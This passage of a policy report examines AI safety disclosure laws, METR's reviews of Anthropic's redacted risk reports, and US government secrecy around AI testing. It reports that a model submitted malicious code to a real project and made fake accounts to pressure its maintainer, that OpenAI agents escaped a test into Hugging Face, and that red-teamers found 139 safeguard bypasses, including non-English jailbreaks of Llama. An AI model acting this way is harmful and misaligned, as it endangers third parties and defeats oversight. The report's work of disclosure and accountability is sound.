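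Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, this is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawmakers had lowered the cap to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. A single fine would have little effect on the largest developers, though a public finding that a company had misled people about a catastrophic risk might drive customers away.

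### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. It also requires large developers to register with the state. The trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration had opened.

A short deadline gets a warning to officials while they can still act on it, but the first account of an incident is the most likely to be wrong. American analysts faced the same problem in June 2025, when they produced a low-confidence assessment of the strikes on Iran within a day. A report due within 72 hours will do less harm if officials treat it as provisional and the company can correct it in private.

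Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two state laws but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to do so. An auditor who can read the original documents could check whether a published summary is fair. The public cannot do this, and in most cases neither can the California authorities.

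The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each such model, and may remove passages only if national security law obliges them to. The model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Because the samples must be random, the company can't pick the most flattering ones. But five samples will often miss a rare failure. If a model misbehaves in 5% of its runs,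 there is a 77% chance that all five will look fine.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of the framework and model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to explain what they removed.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
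|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What only an authority gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework and model report, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
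| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws | Much the same as in California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the company explain redactions? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as in California | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

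California's rules therefore give the public more information than Europe's, which give more to the regulator. Californians can read a framework and a summary, but usually no official has compared them with the underlying tests. European officials can make that comparison, but the public has to trust that they did it well. Europe's larger fines may make companies more careful about what they tell the AI Office. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

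All these laws apply to developers, so they would not have required the NSA to explain its test of Mythos. Bills before the US Congress would create national rules, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Reporting a danger without leaking it

An employee who thinks a company is hiding a dangerous finding can give part of it to a reporter, with the problems that selective leaks cause. Whistleblower laws offer another route by protecting people who take the evidence to someone with the power to investigate, who can then ask the company for the rest.

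SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

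If a whistleblower sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who hears that the company is already dealing with a problem may feel less need to tell a journalist.

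The protection has gaps. According to the legislature's analysis, lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill, although companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and find weaknesses. The new rules also don't cover engineers and salespeople outside the risk teams. Older California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, but a company can have a dangerous finding without breaking the law.

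Existing laws elsewhere cover more people. New York's general whistleblower law also protects former employees and independent contractors, and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois employees have similar protection when they report such a danger to their employer or a public body. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, former workers and job applicants. The AI Office has an online tool for reports.

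California's new rules do not protect anyone who goes to the press. In December, unnamed people told the Financial Times about poor security at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they were employees, they took a risk they might have avoided by reporting to the attorney general instead. The EU directive does protect people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

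Lawmakers have a reasonable case for leaving out the press, because an official can examine the details of a biological test without spreading them. But the public may never hear about a report made to an official, and officials may lack the expertise or the will to follow it up. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports received, which may at least show whether people are using the system.

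### How full are the companies' documents?

A safety framework helps outsiders only if it commits the company to something they could later check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, grades 12 companies' frameworks on how much they promise. Its 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how each company would identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and organise its decisions. Each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion has a score, quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement, so a company that objects to a score can show where it disagrees.

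Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
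| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the columns is more informative than the low scores, because every practice in the right-hand column already appeared in some AI company's framework. A company could object to the low scores by saying that a young industry shouldn't be held to the standards of nuclear power, and the researchers accept that this may explain some of the result. The gap was widest for oversight, where companies can most easily borrow from other industries, yet seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

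Vague wording was common. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several judged their own risks partly by comparison with their competitors', which could let the whole industry relax its standards. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

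SB 53 should help with the last problem, since a large developer now has to give reasons when it materially changes its framework. But it may make frameworks vaguer, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own. Suppose one company promises to pause development if a model takes over a simulated network in five of ten attempts, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model becomes dangerous. Only the first company has given outsiders something to check and the attorney general a possible case against it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

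The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's objection that an earlier round of SaferAI's grading did not take all of the company's safety work into account. SaferAI's staff also helped develop the standard they were using, and scoring involves judgment. A different group might have ranked the companies slightly differently, though it would have had to disagree with SaferAI a great deal to find the typical framework adequate.

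Frameworks describe what a company plans to do. To judge what it found, readers need its test reports, and for chemical and biological tests McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard sets out what these should contain. It groups its requirements under six headings:

- **Relevance to the threat:** which dangerous ability the test measures, what result would suggest that the model has it or lacks it, and a sample question with its answer.
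- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, where the correct answers came from, and who or what marked the model's work.
- **Preparation of the model:** which version the company tested, how that version differs from the one on sale, whether safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.
- **Performance:** the scores, with the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty.
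- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how much the results influenced its decision.

The requirement to state in advance what a result would mean is especially valuable. If a company has written that a score above 60% would suggest a dangerous ability, it can't easily explain away a score of 65%. Comparing the model's score with people's scores also prevents alarm about ordinary results. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions about viruses correctly is less alarming if biology students average 75%.

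STREAM is voluntary, and a company could satisfy SB 53's requirement for a summary while leaving out most of the information STREAM covers. Completing a STREAM report also takes work, which may be a burden when a company has only a week or two between finishing a model and releasing it. But most of the requirements concern facts the testers must already know, such as the number of runs. The standard also makes omissions easier to notice, because readers can see when a company has left the space for a human comparison empty. Someone reading an ordinary system card might never think to look for one.

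### What METR could read and the public could not

In 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, compared some of Anthropic's public documents with private ones. The results offer a rare look at what readers miss when a company removes part of its evidence.

METR had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's February risk report, part of which it reviewed in May (METR, 2026). In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had miscounted one missing answer as a "no".

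The next report covered Anthropic's models as of July. One section argued that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and did neither.

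Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a disaster. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

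Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. If they described behaviour that the monitoring had missed, they could help an intruder, or a future model trained on the published text, avoid detection. But leaving them out made the monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic could have removed the details and still told readers that the missing examples were unfavourable. SB 53 would not clearly have required this, since a company can describe the kind of material it removed without saying whether the material was unfavourable.

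The same report also included a public summary that left out the company's uncertainty. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR said about the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

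Anthropic's public sentence was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about which side of an important threshold it was on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI speeding up its research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quoted METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Five days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current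 models.

### The missing evidence on the pace of research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, had the heaviest redactions. It examined how much faster the company was improving its models and whether AI was the cause. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

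METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR kept its main conclusions but wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

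Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Readers can partly check this figure. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were.

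The public evidence therefore supports roughly the same estimate as METR's, with a similar spread. The hidden evidence seems to have changed the team's confidence more than its estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary on the assessment, Zvi took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, and Zvi also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the evidence had to overcome some doubt. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

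Readers are much less able to judge why research had sped up and whether it would speed up further. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. The material it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this material to challenge either conclusion.

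Some much weaker evidence was not redacted. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff voted with emoji on how much AI helped them, and on average said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and an employee who works faster may still have to wait for a slow experiment to finish. But "12 times faster" makes a better headline than a table of missing measurements, so redacting the best evidence can leave readers arguing about weak figures like this one.

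Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended the redactions at greater length. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be wrong to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off.

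His safety argument is plausible, because a rival that learned which methods had worked could skip the ones that had not. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which passages the company removed for which reason. Telling rivals how Anthropic made its training more efficient would help them more than telling them only how much more efficient it had become, though the figure alone might still encourage them to look for the method. The distinction might not matter under SB 53, because trade secrets are a sufficient ground for redaction by themselves. The law also requires developers to explain redactions only in documents they publish to comply with it, so that duty probably did not apply to METR's assessment.

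METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", given how much was at stake. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Readers can at least tell when text has been redacted. They would not have known that Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the work if METR had not disclosed it. The check was on how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion. In a few other cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

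METR's judgment is easier to rely on because METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a team member, who declined, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and according to Bot Mutiny, it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. That might lead an evaluator to soften its complaints, though METR's were fairly blunt.

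Outsiders can study companies' private data and publish their findings without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference in redaction, since details of how a company speeds up its research are worth more to a competitor than most evidence about whether its agents misbehave.

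Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full version without revealing it to competitors. Legislators would also have to describe it accurately afterwards. If the anonymous officials were right, Senator Warner described the Mythos test inaccurately.

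## What do governments publish of their own AI tests?

The laws that make AI companies publish safety documents do not cover governments, which test many of the same models. Britain's AI Security Institute often publishes its results anyway. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, regularly published assessments until the spring of 2026. In June the White House reportedly told it to stop, and the government has since kept its rules for reviewing new models secret. Much of what the public knows about these American decisions comes from anonymous sources.

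### A report on 139 ways round safeguards

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Llama, Meta's openly released language model, and a tool from Synthesia that generates video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 WIRED article. Llama, for example, would provide information about joining terrorist groups if asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

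NIST never published the finished report. A participant confirmed this on a Williams College website, in a post called *unofficial publication*, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when Donald Trump took office. Several unnamed people told WIRED that NIST had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. If so, officials may have censored themselves without being told to. But a former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Joe Biden, so the change of president may not have been the only obstacle. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment.

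The number 139 means little without the number of attempts and the seriousness of each failure, and companies have since replaced many of the models from that time. Losing what the participants learned about testing methods may matter for longer. They had used NIST's risk framework to plan their attacks and found some of its categories too vague to be useful. That criticism could have helped other testers while giving attackers little help. CAISI later published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, so the government does not treat every exercise of this kind as too dangerous to discuss.

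### The instruction to CAISI

CAISI's best-known public reports were about Chinese models, including its 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American rivals. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, including a score for how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the lead role in testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

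The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access for purposes such as securing critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer because these partners receive the model first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

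On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over the testing. In reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

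If the reports of a halt are right, it was only partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and six days later CAISI and the British institute released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that the British institute had used to test Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 2% and 40%.

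The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It turned none of them into an exploit that could run any code an attacker chose, while the best models did so for 20 on average. The institutes' page is short, but they disclose on it that they limited tokens, included no defenders and switched off the American models' safeguards. Nobody has published as much about the NSA's test of Mythos.

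Both July assessments covered Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. (Kimi K3's weights were due out within days.) The testers therefore had little to keep secret, and probably no confidentiality agreement with the developer. But the choice of models also suited a government that wants customers to buy American. Readers could learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

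Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about news reports that CAISI no longer published its censorship results. Under Trump's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such results "as appropriate", but neither of the July summaries includes a censorship score. In June Budd, the Republican senator, had asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that open findings help other researchers.

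### The framework that nobody may read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The following day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that the White House did not plan to release it at all. The White House declined to comment on that story.

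Some companies got to read the White House's framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft joined a meeting about the framework on 4 August.

Parts of the framework leaked the same day. People who had heard about the meetings told Axios that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, WIRED reported a week later that the White House planned to add open-weight models once they were capable enough. Outsiders had still not seen the framework's text. The newsletter also warned that the government might treat the voluntary framework as compulsory, since the government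 had already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The public knows little else about the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The White House did not respond to CBS's requests for comment. If a company doesn't mention a review, outsiders can't tell whether it skipped the review or received an unwelcome result, as in Ronald Dye's model of silent companies.

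### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and says the group is not seeking the classified tests or thresholds.

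The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. They were almost entirely redacted and revealed little except that two senior technology officials had joined the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, the government refused on 30 October to release any of the records it had found, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

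This refusal is one of the few events in the story with an official document behind it. Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without revealing the contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
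| The "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality |

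Despite the refusal, the index shows that the messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, so officials were already approving organisations for early access five weeks before the date on the framework.

Two of the stated reasons are open to question. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August the White House official spoke of the framework as though it were unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The law sometimes allows this even after someone has requested a document. The privilege for deliberations normally protects advice given before a decision, but the White House had described the framework as complete. A court might still accept both reasons for parts of the text. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on either reason.

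### The testing centre in November

By 8 November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director. Its first director of the year had lasted four days, and the next had left in July after three months. (Khanna wrote in one paragraph that this second director had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him.)

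ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In the same article, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and said only that Trump had set up a new Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

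If so, the centre soon returned, at least partly. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The guide may help other testers, but it covers methods and doesn't include the centre's findings about particular models.

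### Arguments for and against secrecy

Hickok (2026), a strong critic of the June order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that there is a reason to classify the hacking tests. An adversary who saw them could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. The results can also be valuable. If the NSA learns that a new model can break into a certain kind of system, it may want time to protect American systems, and perhaps to use the same weakness against foreign ones. A Semafor column similarly argued that early access gives the government a useful head start in both attack and defence.

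Companies also need some confidentiality. They hand over unreleased models and, according to the government's index, lists of their customers. Government testing in the United States depends on their cooperation, and a company that expects its secrets to leak may share less.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Protect Democracy's lawyers give the example of OpenAI's agents, which escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published long reports within about six weeks. The evaluators working on the problem still can't find out whether the government tests for this kind of escape in its review, so they can't warn officials if it doesn't.

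Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A trusted partner may get a powerful model weeks before its competitors do, and a company that isn't chosen can't learn why. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and does not deserve blind trust. This is a reason to want to see the criteria for choosing partners, but it is not evidence that anyone has chosen them unfairly.

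Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, argued in August about the restrictions on Anthropic that even a justified decision can do damage if nobody understands it, according to CyberScoop. They thought opaque, case-by-case decisions would make Chinese models look more predictable to customers, and they called for a "clear public framework" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

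Most arguments for secrecy concern the tests and their results, while most complaints are about the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, said in the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

### Can the criteria be public if the results are secret?

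Chilson's distinction works well for procedure. Publishing who submits a model, which official decides, how long the review may take and how a company can object would give an attacker almost no help. California already makes AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they judge dangerous abilities, and lets them remove sensitive passages. The federal government could publish its seven pages with similar removals, though it claimed in its October letter that it could not separate out any part for release.

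Deciding whether to publish the threshold is harder. Suppose the government announced that a model would be covered if it completed a certain simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. An attacker would learn little from this, but a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score 45% on that simulation. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing the general standard and keeping the simulations secret.

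Another reason the names of trusted partners are sensitive is that hackers could use a published list to find out which organisations had a powerful unreleased model. The government could instead publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry. Readers could then see whether the programme favoured one industry, but not whether it favoured a particular bank.

Public criteria alone would not let outsiders check whether officials had applied them correctly. Suppose model A passes the simulation in 60% of attempts and model B in 55%, but the government restricts only A. If the scores are secret, the public can't tell that B should have been restricted too. A's developer would know its own score but not B's. A judge or a congressional committee with access to both scores could spot the inconsistency, but only if the rule existed beforehand. Publishing the criteria therefore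 makes secret results easier to review, provided someone independent is allowed to see the results. Hickok notes that the June order does not require the government to give Congress even an unclassified summary.

The opposite arrangement, publishing results but keeping some questions secret, already works. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 with a mixture of public and private tests and published the scores, which lets the public compare models without seeing every question. Publishing scores would be riskier for an unreleased American model with stronger abilities, since a spy agency could use even a bare score to identify which model was worth stealing.

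### What Britain publishes

The British institute publishes results for named American models, such as Mythos Preview, as well as Chinese ones. In 2026 it also reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In October it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate new models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

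The same month, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a report on one of its own tests that had gone wrong. In July, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

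The report was awkward for the institute, which had set up the test, and for Anthropic, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But it gave other testers a specific warning about running such tests with a live internet connection. An agency that kept such an incident secret would avoid some embarrassment, but other testers could then repeat the mistake.

Money probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so it can do less testing and writing. But a smaller budget does not explain an instruction to stop publishing work already finished. British openness has limits too, because the institute chooses which results to release, and readers usually can't tell how many others it has.

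### What should national institutes share with each other?

Britain and the United States belong to the AAIMES Network, which has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and few of the other members can test an unreleased model themselves, so most rely on what the British and American institutes tell them.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that an AI safety institute ask two questions before sharing information with the network. The first is whether the information includes a company's secrets, and the second is whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the paper recommends sharing it. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it from the network for now, though it might still share it with one trusted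 ally. If the answers are unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Test results after a model's release, detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities |
| Keep from the network for now | Test results before release, early access to models, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

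The same test result can move from the bottom tier to the middle one when the model is released, because secrecy then protects the company less. But allies who want to prepare their defences need the result before release, when Thurnherr would keep it from most of them. She suggests that the level of detail matters too. An institute could tell the network that an upcoming model is much better at hacking without explaining how the testers got it to hack.

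Sharing can lead every institute to adopt the same tests, and they may then all make the same mistake, as foreign intelligence services may have done over Iraq's weapons. So it is useful for some institutes to repeat each other's work with different methods, even though this takes longer.

The network has so far made public progress mainly on the information in Thurnherr's top tier. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good testing practice, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

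### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would give officials more evidence, but the public would see it only if the final law required publication or the regulator chose to publish it.

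Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The public would then know that any released model had passed, which nobody can assume under the voluntary framework. A hospital or a bank would still not learn from the approval alone what had worried the testers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see internal tests that a company might leave out of its public summary, including the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. But if they had to keep all of it confidential, the public would rely on their judgment as it now relies on METR's.

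Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. In August, Trahan had said it was "disappointing" that the White House would not publish its own framework. A regulator that could not fine a company for missing a binding standard could still publish its findings, and customers and investors could then put pressure on the company. If the findings stayed secret, the regulator would have to rely much more on its power to block a model.

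## What rules are proposed for reviewing and releasing dangerous findings?

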